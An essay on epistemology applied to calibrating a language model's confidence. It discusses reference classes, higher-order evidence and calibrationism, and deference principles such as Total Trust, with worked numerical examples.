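The model's expressed certainty could instead determine k. In *LLM-Prior* (2025), a language model turned verbal descriptions of a coin into Beta distributions. When the description expressed great certainty that the coin usually landed heads, the model produced a prior worth 18 heads and 2 tails. Eight heads in ten tosses then lowered the mean probability of heads only from 0.90 to 0.87. This is reasonable if the person describing the coin has grounds for that certainty. But this method would be a bad way to treat a model's judgement of itself,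 because the more overconfident the model was about that judgement, the more scores it would take to correct it.

A better guide is how close the model's self-assessments have come to its scored accuracy in the past. Suppose it has estimated its accuracy on many kinds of question, and people have then scored its answers. If v is the variance of the misses, meaning the average squared miss once one has removed any average bias, then a Beta distribution with mean m has the same spread when

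k = m(1 − m)/v − 1.

This comes from matching the distribution's mean and variance to the data, as *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) does when it fits Beta distributions to confidence scores. With m at 0.85 and a typical miss of 8 points, v is 0.0064 and k is 18.9, or about 20. A typical miss of 4 points would raise k to about 79, and one of 16 points would lower it to about 4. With 75 right out of 100, the estimate would be 0.794 for the 4-point miss and 0.754 for the 16-point miss.

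The model has to subtract its average bias first because that part of its error is predictable. If its past self-assessments were 6 points too high on average and varied around that average by 8 points, their typical distance from the truth was 10 points, since 6² + 8² = 10². Using the 10 points without correcting the self-assessment of 0.85 would make k about 12, and a record of 4 right out of 5 would then give an estimate of 0.835. Subtracting the 6 points lowers the self-assessment to 0.79, and using the remaining 8 points raises k to about 25. The estimate is then 0.792, so the user with the 0.80 threshold would not rely on the answer.

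Short records also make self-assessments look worse than they are. If the true accuracy on a topic is 80%, chance alone will move the score on 100 questions by about 4 points. Removing that variance from an 8-point typical miss leaves 6.9 points, and k rises from 19 to about 26. With only 25 questions per topic, chance would account for the full 8 points, so the data would fit a model with perfect self-assessments and couldn't be used to estimate k.

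A model can have a large k without having any insight into itself. If it claimed 80% accuracy on every topic and its actual accuracy ranged from 75% to 85%, its misses would be small, but anyone who knew its overall accuracy could have done as well. To find out whether the self-assessments add anything, one should compare their misses with those of the overall average, which *DIAG* uses as its prior for each topic.

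### Which past answers count as similar?

The most serious difficulty for the rule is choosing which answers to count in the record. Roush defines a calibration curve for a particular person and a particular proposition. But a single answer about the treaty's date is either right or wrong and can't show how often such answers are right, so the scores have to come from other questions that someone judges similar enough. This is a case of the reference-class problem, which arises because one thing belongs to many groups with different frequencies.

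Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate it with a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people there, only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts paid, and so did 2 of the 3 Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The probability that he failed to pay seems to be 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on the group one uses. (With these exact numbers there is a way out. Nine Scouts and two Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one of those who paid must be both a Scout and a Canadian, and that can only be Alfred. If 20 people had paid, the puzzle would stand.)

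The treaty answer also belongs to several groups. Suppose that among the answers the model gives at 0.90, 82% of those about history are right, but only 64% of those that are dates. Both figures are relevant, and neither group contains the other. The Principal Principle applies only if the model has no other relevant evidence. Once the model knows that its answer is a date, the overall 75% may no longer be the right value of y.

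Roush advises using the most specific class whose properties one has reason to think relevant and for which one has data. This is sensible, but the more specific the class, the fewer answers it contains. If the record includes only three answers about treaty dates given with credence 0.90, and all three are right, nobody should conclude that the model is always right about treaties.

Small classes are especially risky if the model chooses among them after seeing the scores. If a model's true accuracy is 75% on each of 20 topics, and each topic has five scored answers, then on average nearly five topics will show a perfect record by luck. The model could usually cite one of these to justify keeping its stated credence of 0.90.

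The formula for combining the self-assessment with the record can also combine a narrow class with a wider one, using the wider class as the prior. If the overall 75% is given the weight of 20 answers, three right answers out of three about treaties raise the estimate to (15 + 3)/23, or 0.783. The model can therefore use the narrow class without treating its accuracy as 100%. But it still has to choose the wider class. Starting from the 82% for history would give 0.843, and starting from the 64% for dates would give 0.687. The formula does not determine which class to start from, even though the choice changes whether the user should rely on the answer.

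Changing what one means by probability doesn't avoid the reference class problem. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the problem affect the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations as well as the frequentist one. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that someone who treats probabilities as credences must still decide which objective facts should constrain them.

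More data can help if the model answers many questions. Suppose the figures for history and dates each come from 100 answers, and 20 answers belong to both groups. One correction assigns 0.90 to those 20 answers, 0.80 to the other history answers and 0.575 to the other dates. Another assigns 0.50, 0.90 and 0.675. Both match the 82% for history and the 64% for dates exactly, but the first gives the treaty answer 0.90 and the second gives it 0.50. Counting how many of the 20 shared answers were right would help test the corrections, because at least one of them must miss the observed rate by 20 points or more.

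Roth and Tolbert describe a general procedure for reconciling two sets of predictions that often disagree. Each round takes the cases where the first set is substantially higher, or those where it is substantially lower, whichever group is larger. At least one set must be wrong on average about that group, and correcting its predictions there lowers its Brier score. The rounds continue until the two sets agree closely on nearly all cases, and they must end because the score cannot fall below zero. They estimate that agreement within 5 points on 95% of cases, starting from Brier scores of at most 0.1, would take about 800 rounds and up to 34,000 scored examples.

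This shows that a model with a large record need not choose the class arbitrarily. It does not identify the correct probability for the treaty answer, as Roth and Tolbert acknowledge about single cases in general. Roush says that Re-Cal gives a unique response to self-doubt, which is true once y is fixed, but the choice of class can change y. The self-assessment also depends on that choice. If the model's 85% is for history questions, while the 75% covers all its answers at 0.90, the two figures estimate different things, and no value of k makes it right to average them.

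## Does the evidence still count once reliability is known?

Suppose the model has decided which of its past answers resemble the one about the treaty, and 75% of those were right. The evidence that led it to 1648 is no weaker than before. The 75% is a fact about the model rather than the treaty, so it isn't obvious why it should change what the model believes about the treaty's date.

The 75% is what philosophers call higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well one has judged one's evidence. Evidence about the treaty itself is first-order evidence. Ye's *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* illustrates the difference with a detective who concludes from fingerprints and witnesses that Jack is a murderer. If the detective learns that someone planted the fingerprints, the fingerprints no longer support that conclusion. But they still support whatever they supported before if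 the detective instead learns that a drug has made their judgements about murders no better than coin tosses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this kind of self-doubt is specific to one person. A colleague who had not taken the drug could draw the same conclusion from the same file and have no reason to doubt it.

The standard example is a starker version of Roush's pilot. In *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, Schoenfield (2015) describes a pilot flying to Hawaii whose evidence settles whether she has enough fuel to get there. She calculates that she does. Ground control then warns her that she is at risk of oxygen deprivation, and that pilots at her altitude get such calculations right only 50% of the time. Many people think her credence should now be 0.5, even if she calculated correctly.

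### People as thermometers

Calibrationism is the view that one's credence should equal one's expected reliability, which is the average of the reliabilities one might have, weighted by how likely one thinks each is. It explains why the pilot should have a credence of 0.5 rather than just being somewhat less confident. If ground control had given her a figure of 60%, her credence should have been 0.6.

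The most persuasive argument for the view compares people to thermometers, a comparison Roger White discusses. Suppose a thermometer reads 53 degrees, you know it is right half the time, and you have nothing else to go on. You should be 50% confident that the temperature is 53 degrees. It would be absurd to reason that the temperature is 53 and the thermometer reads 53, so it must be working today. The pilot would make the same mistake if she reasoned that she has enough fuel and that she concluded that she does, so this must be one of the times when a pilot at her altitude gets it right.

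The comparison gives exactly 0.5 only if the reading is all the evidence you have. In a later paper, *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, Schoenfield works out what should happen otherwise. Let p be your credence before the reading, and let r be the probability that the instrument reads correctly, whichever answer is true. After a reading in favour of the proposition, your credence should be

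pr/(pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)).

When the reliability r is 0.5, the final credence equals the prior, p. So a pilot who was 80% sure she had enough fuel before she looked at any gauge should return to 0.8 when she learns that her calculation is no better than chance. If r were 0.6, her credence should be 0.857. It would equal r only if she had started at 0.5.

Unlike an r of this kind, the 75% on the model's record already reflects how likely such answers were to be right before the model judged them, so the model can adopt it without combining it with a prior.

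### Setting one's own reasoning aside

Calibrationism needs a second principle, which Christensen and others call Independence, that one has to assess one's reliability without relying on the reasoning in question. Otherwise the pilot could argue, circularly, that her evidence guarantees she has enough fuel, and so rate her reliability far above 50%. Schoenfield infers that whether the pilot actually reasoned well cannot affect her expected reliability, so it is still supposed to be 50% even though she did reason well.

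It is hard to specify how much the model has to set aside. If it sets aside all its information about the treaty question, it can't identify the answer as a date, so it can't use its 64% accuracy on dates. If it sets aside only the last step of its reasoning, it can derive 1648 again by slightly different reasoning and treat that as evidence of its own reliability.

The model still has to use some knowledge of the subject when it assesses its reliability. If its answer had been 3048, it should have given that answer almost no credence, whatever its record, because nobody has signed a treaty in that year. But this check and the reasoning behind 1648 both rely on information about when people signed treaties. A precise version of Independence has to allow the check while excluding the reasoning.

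For very large questions, the principle may leave you with nothing from which to judge your reliability. Schoenfield reports Adam Elga's suggestion that if you set aside all your moral beliefs, for example, there may be no answer to how reliable you are about morality. Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, assume that somebody can formulate the principle properly. They acknowledge that if nobody can, this is a problem for every view on which higher-order evidence changes what one should believe about the original question.

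### Anton and Anna

Even with Independence in place, calibrationism seems too lenient. Sliwa and Horowitz imagine Anton, an anaesthetist choosing between two doses of a drug. His evidence strongly supports dose B, and he concludes that B is right. Then Sam, the hospital chef, says he put reason-distorting mushrooms in Anton's food, and that doctors in that state prescribe the right dose only 60% of the time. The mushrooms were ordinary porcini, but neither of them knows this. Anton lowers his credence in B to 0.6.

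In the next room, Anna has the same evidence but misreads it and concludes that A is right. She hears the same story from Sam and ends up with credence 0.6 in A. Calibrationism treats the two doctors alike and doesn't count Anna's misreading as a mistake, since each has matched their credence to their expected reliability. But if B is the right dose, her misreading makes her less accurate than Anton, with a Brier score of 0.36 compared with his 0.16.

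This problem can arise even for someone who has never had reason to doubt herself. Suppose her evidence supports a claim to degree 0.8, but this once she misreads it and becomes 80% confident that the claim is false. Under calibrationism, her confidence is rational because it matches her expected reliability of 0.8.

Sliwa and Horowitz therefore propose a principle called Evidential Calibration. When one's evidence favours a proposition over its negation, one's credence in that proposition should equal the expected reliability of one's educated guess about it. Reliability determines how confident to be in the answer the evidence favours. Both doctors should then have credence 0.6 in B, and Anna is at fault for having it in A. For someone with no self-doubt, the principle amounts to following the evidence. A forecaster who knows that rain follows particular data 75% of the time, and is certain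 of reading the data correctly, should be 75% confident of rain.

The obvious reply is that Anna can't apply the principle. She thinks the evidence favours A, so if she tries to follow the principle, she will put her 0.6 in A, as before. To comply, she would have to read the evidence correctly, and she has just learned that she may be unable to.

Anton is also in a strange position, because he complies with the principle but can't be sure that he does. He thinks there is a 40% chance that the evidence favours A, in which case the principle requires a credence of only 0.4 in B. His best estimate of the credence he ought to have is therefore 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52, but the principle requires him to stay at 0.6. Sliwa and Horowitz accept that a rational person can be in this state. They think the alternative is worse, because it would rule out nearly all rational uncertainty about what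 one's evidence supports.

They also face the objection that their view ignores the strength of the evidence. On that view, as long as Anton's expected reliability is 60%, his credence in B should be 0.6 whether the evidence supports B to degree 0.7 or 0.99. They reply that self-doubt can be warranted even when the evidence is strong. The steps of a long mathematical proof support its conclusion as strongly as anything can, but a drugged mathematician should still doubt it.

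### Schoenfield's dilemma

Schoenfield thinks that calibrationists have no good way to say which proposition should get a credence of 0.6 when your expected reliability is 60%. There are two candidates, and both lead to problems. One is your judgement, meaning whatever you would find most likely on the first-order evidence alone. (In this sense, the pilot still judges that she has enough fuel after her credence drops to 0.5.) The other is the proposition that the evidence actually supports.

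Assigning the 0.6 to your judgement makes it too easy to count as rational. Suppose a coin lands heads 100 times in a row and Schoenfield concludes that the next toss will be tails. She has an excellent record of simple reasoning about coins in the morning after coffee. If her confidence in tails matches that record, it counts as rational, even though she has committed the gambler's fallacy. Requiring good grounds for thinking oneself reliable doesn't help, because people have such grounds for most of their everyday reasoning.

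A calibrationist could weaken the view to say that matching one's reliability is necessary for a rational credence but not sufficient. Someone who misread the evidence might then have no rational credence available. Schoenfield shows how odd this is by supposing that the pilot is told her reliability is 60%. If she judged correctly that she has enough fuel, she should drop to 0.6 and turn back, since a weekend in Hawaii isn't worth a 40% risk of death. If she judged wrongly, no credence is rational for her. So turning back can be rational only if she has enough fuel to keep going.

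Evidential Calibration avoids these results by giving the 0.6 to whatever the evidence supports, but it can then no longer rely on the argument from thermometers. If a thermometer is right half the time, you should be 50% confident in its reading, not in the actual temperature, whatever that is. The 0.6 is how often your judgement is right, so it is unclear why it should be your confidence in a proposition you judged false.

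Rules of this kind can also overcorrect. Schoenfield imagines a parent who is 80% confident that their child will win a dance competition and learns that they always overrate their children's chances by 20 percentage points. The evidence must therefore support 60%. A rule that subtracts 20 points from whatever the evidence supports would lower the parent's confidence to 40%.

She herself suggests that calibrationism is a principle of reasoning and doesn't describe which beliefs a body of evidence supports. Under this principle, Anna should move from the conclusion that A is right to a credence of 0.6 in A, even though that credence doesn't fit her evidence.

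This seems the best way to understand the correction of a trained model. The people correcting it have the number it wrote, 0.90, and a record of how such answers turned out. They don't need to know what the evidence about the treaty supports, and if they did, they would have little use for the model's answer. The refinement part of the model's Brier score reflects how well it uses evidence, which is a separate matter.

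Ye's answer is a version of calibrationism in which doubts about one's reliability discount the evidence. A simple calculation, which is not Ye's own, shows how a discount might work. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and that the evidence supports one of them to degree s. Someone reading the evidence picks out the supported answer with probability w and otherwise picks the other one, regardless of which is true. The probability that their answer is right is

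ws + (1 − w)(1 − s).

A reader with w of 0.8 should have credence 0.65 in their answer if the evidence supports one side to degree 0.75, and 0.77 if the degree is 0.95. The strength of the evidence still matters, though less than it would for a perfect reader, and it stops mattering only when w is 0.5.

The formula also explains why the strength of the evidence seemed not to matter in Anton's case. His overall reliability stayed at 60% as the strength of the evidence rose from 0.7 to 0.99, which is possible only if his probability of reading the evidence correctly fell from 0.75 to about 0.60. If the mushrooms instead impaired his reading by a fixed amount, stronger evidence would make him more reliable and should leave him more confident.

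Discounting alone doesn't help Anna, however. She can use it to decide how much weight to give the evidence, but she still has to work out which dose the evidence favours.

### Does calibrating sacrifice accuracy?

Calibrationism also seems to conflict with conditioning. Suppose that before takeoff, the pilot has a credence of 0.95 that she will have enough fuel if the gauges give certain readings. Also assuming that she will be short of oxygen doesn't change this credence, because her oxygen has no effect on the fuel. Once she is in the air and sees those readings, her credence should therefore be 0.95 if she conditions on everything she learns, but 0.5 if she calibrates.

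As Schoenfield explains in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, Greaves and Wallace showed in 2006 that conditioning is the updating method that maximises expected accuracy, judged by one's earlier credences. Given those gauge readings, the pilot on the ground expects a Brier score of 0.0475 from a credence of 0.95 and 0.25 from a credence of 0.5, where lower is better. If she knows she will calibrate, she should even prefer that nobody tell her about the hypoxia.

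Ordinary conditioning can handle faulty instruments without this conflict. Before you look at a wall, you can have a high credence that it is red given that it looks red, but a credence of only 0.5 given that it looks red and your colour vision is no better than chance. Learning that your colour vision is that poor then lowers your confidence. One might hope to treat reasoning the same way, with the pilot starting out undecided about what the gauge readings support and learning the answer from her own calculation.

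Schoenfield argues that this doesn't work. If the pilot should be undecided about what the readings support, the readings alone should leave her with a credence of 0.5 about the fuel. But then they support neither conclusion, and a calculation with the result that they support one of them is wrong. Schoenfield suggests that the pilot is instead uncertain about what credence she would reach after thinking. In forming an immediate credence, the pilot can defer to that later one as she would to an expert's, and stop deferring when she learns that she is short of oxygen. A language model that has not yet worked through a question can be similarly uncertain about where its reasoning will lead.

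Defenders of calibrating can also question whether it conflicts with conditioning. Christensen pointed out that the pilot's knowledge of the time changes between the ground and the air. While she is on the ground, knowing that she will be hypoxic at ten on Monday morning gives her no reason to doubt her thinking, but once she knows it is that time, she has reason to doubt her current calculation. In the air, she should therefore use the credence she has on the ground when she supposes that it is ten on Monday and that she is relying on a calculation made in the air. That credence can be well below 0.95, and a rule of conditioning that allows for the passing of time can accommodate it.

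This still leaves the argument from accuracy, but the comparison between 0.0475 and 0.25 is unfair. The lower score belongs to a plan that the pilot can't expect to carry out. To end up at 0.95 when the readings support it, she would have to calculate correctly in the air. What she can actually do is calculate and believe the result. If hypoxia makes her results random, she will have credence 0.95 half the time and 0.05 the other half, with an expected score of

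0.5 × 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.9025 = 0.4525.

Dropping to 0.5 gives 0.25. Calibrating is the more accurate of the plans available to her, and she should want ground control to warn her.

The same reasoning supports a credence of 0.6 for Anton, since that gives the best expected Brier score for a judgement that is right 60% of the time.

The reply assumes the pilot has no trustworthy record of what she would have concluded on the ground. If she had worked out before takeoff which readings mean enough fuel, and written them on a card, she should follow the card. The reply also assumes that rationality depends on what a fallible person can plan to do. Someone who thinks rationality depends only on the evidence can accept all the arithmetic and still reject calibrationism.

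### Following the evidence regardless

In 2005, Tom Kelly defended a view of that kind, which Schoenfield calls the Right Reasons view. On this view, a person's credence should match what the first-order evidence supports, regardless of what they believe about themselves. It implies that Anton should stay highly confident in B and that Anna should become highly confident too.

Ye's detective case shows why this is tempting. The fingerprints still support Jack's guilt after the detective learns about the drug, and the drug is not evidence of his innocence, so it is hard to see how the total evidence could fail to support his guilt. But believing what the total evidence supports then seems to require the detective to believe that Jack did it while also believing that this judgement was in effect a coin toss, which seems incoherent.

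White's criticism of mixed views such as Evidential Calibration points to the same conclusion. White asks why the evidence should determine which dose Anton favours but not how confident he should be.

It is then hard to say what Anton should think about himself. He might conclude that he must be immune to the mushrooms, since B is right and he chose it, but this repeats the pilot's circular argument. Or he might stay highly confident in B while being only 60% confident that his evidence supports it, a combination philosophers call level-splitting. Sliwa and Horowitz picture him reaching for the syringe while admitting that he has no right to be so sure. After enough patients, he could also infer from his own answers that the mushrooms never affected him, a form of circular reasoning called bootstrapping.

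By 2010 Kelly had come to hold that both kinds of evidence count. Schoenfield notes that, on this view, the pilot might lose some confidence without dropping to 0.5.

Calibrationism has a real drawback when the higher-order evidence is misleading. Anton had the right answer for good reasons and lost confidence because of a false story about mushrooms. A scored record can also mislead if it is short or covers the wrong kind of question, but a long and relevant one is much better evidence than Sam's confession. It shows what happened when the model tried to believe what its evidence supported, and a quarter of the answers it gave with 0.90 confidence were wrong. Advising the model to follow the evidence about the treaty won't help, because it was already trying to follow the evidence when it gave every one of those answers.

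## How can one defer to a function that doubts itself?

Anton, the anaesthetist who believed he had eaten bad mushrooms, was unsure which dose his evidence supported. If a rational person can be unsure of that, then the credences that best fit the evidence can include some doubt about which credences fit it best. Philosophers call a credence function modest if it includes this doubt. A modest function may be the one that deserves deference, even though it assigns that a probability below one. A doctor who thinks a colleague may be the better judge has modest credences, as does a language model that gives some credence to another model being more reliable.

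Modesty is a problem for any principle that equates deferring with copying. It also suggests a weaker kind of deference, which suits overconfident sources as well as modest ones.

### Why copying a modest function fails

Let R be the reference function, whatever it turns out to be, and let r be one particular credence function that R might be. To copy R is to have

C(q | R = r) = r(q)

for every proposition q. Gallow, in *Local and Global Deference*, gives the name Rational Reflection to the version in which R is the ideally rational credence function for someone with one's evidence. For short, call whoever has the credences R the expert. (This is looser than DeGroot's use of the word, since it leaves open whether one should adopt the expert's probabilities unchanged.)

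Suppose you know that the expert is either Bob or Carol, and you give some credence to each possibility. Bob has credence 0.8 that he is the expert and 0.2 that Carol is. Let b be Bob's credence function.

1. Your credence that Bob is the expert, given that Bob is the expert, must be 1. This holds for any proposition conditional on itself.
2. Rational Reflection requires your credence in any proposition, given that Bob is the expert, to equal Bob's credence in it.
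3. Bob's credence that he is the expert is b(R = b) = 0.8.
4. So your credence that Bob is the expert, given that he is, must be both 1 and 0.8.

The same contradiction arises for any r that gives less than full credence to R = r. As Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deference Done Better*, you can satisfy Rational Reflection only if you are certain that the expert is not modest. That is far too strict, because patients do well to listen to good doctors even though few good doctors are certain that nobody's judgement is better than theirs.

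### Elga's repair and the anti-expert

Adam Elga's diagnosis, from 2013, is that the supposition "Bob is the expert" contains information that Bob doesn't have. You should therefore copy the credences Bob would have after learning it:

C(q | R = r) = r(q | R = r).

This is New Rational Reflection. If Bob learned that he was the expert, his credence in that would rise from 0.8 to 1, which matches yours, so the contradiction disappears. If an expert was already certain of being the expert, learning it changes nothing, and the new principle agrees with the old one.

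Dorst (2016), in *Evidence*, shows why the extra information can matter for ordinary questions too. Mil is an engineer with credence 0.7 that a plane is safe. Two colleagues have the same evidence, but one has credence 0.9 and the other 0.5, and Mil isn't sure which of the three has responded to it correctly. On her own she would be fairly doubtful about the plane, but she respects the confident colleague and has moved up to 0.7 out of caution. If she learns that 0.7 was the rational credence, she also learns that the confident colleague was wrong, so she should drop to 0.6. These numbers fit if, for example, she gives the confident colleague a 40% chance of being right, the doubtful one 20% and herself 40%, since 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.7.

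New Rational Reflection is a sensible requirement, but it is too weak to fully capture deference, because you can satisfy it while regarding the expert as reliably wrong. Dorst and colleagues use a case with two possible worlds, to which you give 0.5 each. Whichever world is actual, the expert gives it 0.2 and gives the other 0.8. You satisfy New Rational Reflection because once you suppose which credence function the expert has, you know which world is actual, and an expert who learned the same thing would know it too. But if you let this expert choose which world you bet on at even odds, you are sure to lose. The expert's Brier score is certain to be 0.64, which is worse than your 0.25.

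Requiring your credence to equal your average estimate of the expert's can admit an anti-expert and exclude a good expert. The anti-expert passes this test, since 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. Suppose a good expert gives the first world 0.9 if it is actual and gives the second world 0.8 if that one is. Your average estimate of this expert's credence in the first world is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. Your own credence is 0.5, so the expert fails the test, even though the expert is closer to the truth than you are in both worlds.

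Dorst gives a less artificial example of an anti-expert, adapted from Timothy Williamson, in which you glimpse a clock without numerals. The hour hand is equally likely to point at any of twelve positions. Suppose your evidence after the glimpse leaves three positions open, the true one and its two neighbours, with a third of your credence on each. If the hand is at 2, you should have credence 2/3 that it is at an odd number, because 1 and 3 are odd. If it is at 3, you should have credence 2/3 that it is at an even number. Wherever the hand was, your evidence would favour the wrong answer about whether the number was odd or even, and you could know this before you looked. Elga designed New Rational Reflection to allow this, but Dorst takes the case as proof that something is missing.

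### Total Trust

What is missing is any requirement that the expert's confidence go along with the truth. Dorst first proposed that if you learn the expert is at least 70% confident of something, you should be at least 70% confident of it, and likewise for every other level. Dorst and colleagues extend this from propositions to quantities. A quantity X has a numerical value in each possible world, like the number of millimetres of rain tomorrow or the payoff of a bet. A person's estimate of X, written E(X), is the average of its possible values, weighted by that person's credences. A proposition is the special case that has the value 1 where it is true and 0 where it is false, so one's estimate of it is just one's credence. Total Trust is the principle that, for every quantity X and every number t,

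E_C(X | E_R(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

Given that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, yours should be at least t. Applying this to −X shows that, given that the expert's estimate of X is at most t, yours should be at most t.

Bob's modesty does no harm here. The expert may not already know that the expert's estimate is high, but learning this should normally raise the estimate further and so keep it above t. An exact match is less secure, because extra information can move a credence away from an exact value in either direction.

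The good expert shows how this works. You give each world 0.5. Let X have the value u in the first world and v in the second, and suppose u is larger. If the first world is actual, the expert's estimate of X is 0.9u + 0.1v. If the second is actual, it is 0.2u + 0.8v, which is lower. There are three places where t can fall:

- If t is no higher than the lower estimate, you learn nothing from the fact that the expert's estimate is at least t. Yours stays at 0.5u + 0.5v, which is above 0.2u + 0.8v and therefore above t.
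- If t lies above the lower estimate but not above the higher one, you learn that the first world is actual. Your estimate becomes u, which is above 0.9u + 0.1v and therefore above t.
- If t is above both estimates, the condition can't hold and the principle requires nothing.

If v is larger, the same reasoning applies with the worlds swapped, and if u and v are equal, every estimate is the same. So you totally trust this expert. You still can't copy their credences, because if you learned that they gave the first world 0.9, you would know you were in the first world and your credence in it would be 1. You don't totally trust the anti-expert, who has credence 0.8 in the first world only when the second is actual. Given that their credence in the first world is at least 0.8, yours is 0, but total trust requires it to be at least 0.8.

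For larger cases, Dorst and colleagues give a test that doesn't require checking every quantity. Each credence function the expert might have should be a weighted average of the function it would become on learning that it is the expert's and the other functions that it gives some chance of being the expert's. Your own credences should also be an average of the functions you think the expert might have. The good expert's 0.9 passes because it is a weighted average of 1 and the 0.2 that the expert would have in the second world: 7/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 0.2 = 0.9. The anti-expert's 0.2 fails because any average of 1 and 0.8 is at least 0.8.

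Total Trust permits a wide range of responses to disagreement between peers. The person who reasoned well may keep their first hunch in full, which is close to the Right Reasons view, all the peers may converge on one credence, or they may do anything in between. So Total Trust does not determine how much Anton should lower his confidence in dose B. It only rules out patterns of revision that would make the resulting credences a bad guide.

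### Letting the expert decide

The main reason to take Total Trust seriously is that it is equivalent to a condition about decisions that we care about anyway. Suppose you face a decision and, before learning the expert's probabilities, can either choose for yourself or have the choice made using those probabilities and your own payoffs. Dorst and colleagues say you value the expert if, for every possible decision, you expect to do at least as well by handing it over. They proved that, as long as there are finitely many worlds, you value an expert exactly when you totally trust them.

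To see why trust leads to delegation, suppose you can let an expert decide whether you take a bet that pays X. The expert takes it when their estimate of X is above 0. By Total Trust, your own estimate of X in those cases is also above 0, so you want them to take it. When their estimate is 0 or less, so is yours, and you are content for them to leave it. You therefore expect delegating to do at least as well as either always taking the bet or always leaving it. Any choice between two options has this form if X is the difference between their payoffs.

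With more options the argument needs another step. Suppose you would rather stick to some fixed option than delegate, so your estimate of that option's advantage over delegating is positive. By Total Trust, the expert's estimate must then be positive under at least one of the credence functions the expert might have. Let t be the largest such estimate across all the options and all those functions. An expert with the function that gives t would choose the option in question, because a better one would have produced a larger estimate. But when the expert chooses that option, sticking to it and delegating have the same result, so its true advantage is 0. Ties aside, then, your estimate of its advantage is 0 given that the expert's is at least t. Since t is positive, Total Trust fails.

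The other direction is easier. If Total Trust fails, there is some quantity on which you wouldn't follow the expert. Suppose that when their estimate of X is at least £10, yours is £8, and the choice is between X and a sure amount just under £10. The expert takes X whenever their estimate reaches £10, but you would prefer the money in those cases, so you would do better to take the sure amount every time than to let the expert choose.

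It matters that the principle covers quantities as well as propositions. In the published version of *Evidence*, Dorst conjectured that trusting the expert's probabilities, including conditional probabilities, would be enough to justify delegating. He and his colleagues used a computer to find a counterexample with three worlds and a bet that pays 29 in the first, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third.

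| Whose credences | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Estimated payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yours | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |
| The expert's, if world 1 is actual | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.90 |
| The expert's, if world 2 is actual | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| The expert's, if world 3 is actual | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

You trust every one of this expert's probabilities, conditional or not. But the expert will take the bet in every possible world, and you expect the bet to lose money. You already knew that the expert's estimate would be above 0, so learning that it is leaves yours at −0.26, and Total Trust fails.

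### Accuracy on every proper score

A second equivalence involves accuracy rather than decisions. You totally trust an expert about a quantity exactly when you expect their estimate of it to be at least as accurate as yours on every proper scoring rule. Benjamin Levinstein proved a version for propositions in 2019, and Dorst and colleagues extended it to estimates of any quantity.

Mark Schervish linked scores to decisions by showing that, for a single proposition, every proper score is in effect a weighted sum of losses from simple bets, each worth taking above a certain credence. The Brier score gives all these thresholds equal weight, while another score might give most of its weight to thresholds near 0.95. If you expect the expert to do at least as well as you at every threshold, you expect them to do at least as well on every such sum. If you expect them to do worse over some range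 of thresholds, you expect to do better than them on a score with nearly all its weight in that range.

A better Brier score alone is therefore a poor reason to delegate everything. Dorst and colleagues describe an expert whom you expect to beat you on the Brier score for every proposition, but whom you don't trust. You give three worlds credences of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. If either of the first two is actual, the expert gives the three worlds 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and if the third is actual, the expert agrees with you. On whether the first world is actual, you expect a Brier score of 0.165 from the expert and 0.24 from yourself. But given that the expert's credence in the first world is at least 0.9, yours is only 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. A bet that wins £15 if the first world is actual and loses £85 otherwise is worth taking only above a credence of 0.85. The expert would take it in the first two worlds,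 for an expected loss to you of £2.50, whereas you would decline it. Overconfidence near the top of the scale worsens the Brier score only slightly but leads to large losses on bets like this.

If the Brier score is the only reasonable measure of accuracy, as some philosophers think, then the equivalence between trust and expected accuracy fails, because one can expect a function to have a better Brier score without trusting it. Dorst and colleagues take this as some reason to accept many measures, since it is natural to think that we prefer to base decisions on an expert's probabilities because we expect them to be more accurate. The accuracy result also applies to scores for one quantity at a time. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) points out that characterising trust on all quantities together would require a suitable class of scores for whole credence functions.

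### Trusting a forecaster about rain

So far we have assumed that the expert is an expert on everything, but most real experts are not. One can trust a weather forecaster about rain without trusting her about the stock market. Total Trust becomes local if one restricts it to quantities that depend on a particular question and requires both the half for estimates of at least t and the half for estimates of at most t.

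Suppose a weather forecaster called Alice (a different Alice from Roush's friend) gives the chance of rain as 100%, 75%, 25% or 0%. She knows what her own forecasts are and isn't modest. Over 100 days, you expect the following.

| Alice's forecast | Days | Days with rain | Your credence in rain, given her forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 52 | 13 | 0.25 |
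| 0% | 12 | 0 | 0.00 |

Before you hear a forecast, your credence in rain is 0.40. If you learn that Alice says 75%, it becomes 0.70, so you think she is overconfident at that level and don't copy her. But you do trust her about rain. If you learn only that her forecast is at least 75%, your credence is (6 + 21)/36 = 0.75. If you learn only that it is at most 25%, your credence is 13/64, or about 0.20. At the remaining thresholds, your credence also stays within the bound you learn.

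A bet that wins £28 if it rains and loses £72 if it doesn't is worth taking above a credence of 0.72. On your own, with a credence of 0.40, you would never take it and would gain nothing. Alice would take it on the 36 days when she says 75% or more, winning 27 times and losing 9, for a total gain of £108. Delegating to her is therefore better than deciding without her.

You can do better still by hearing her forecast and correcting it. When she says 75%, you would correct it to 0.70 and decline the bet, because betting on those days loses £60 in total. You would bet only when she says 100%, and gain £168 over the 100 days. The expected Brier scores rank the three approaches the same way: 0.24 for your unaided 0.40, 0.16125 for Alice's forecasts and 0.1605 for the corrected ones.

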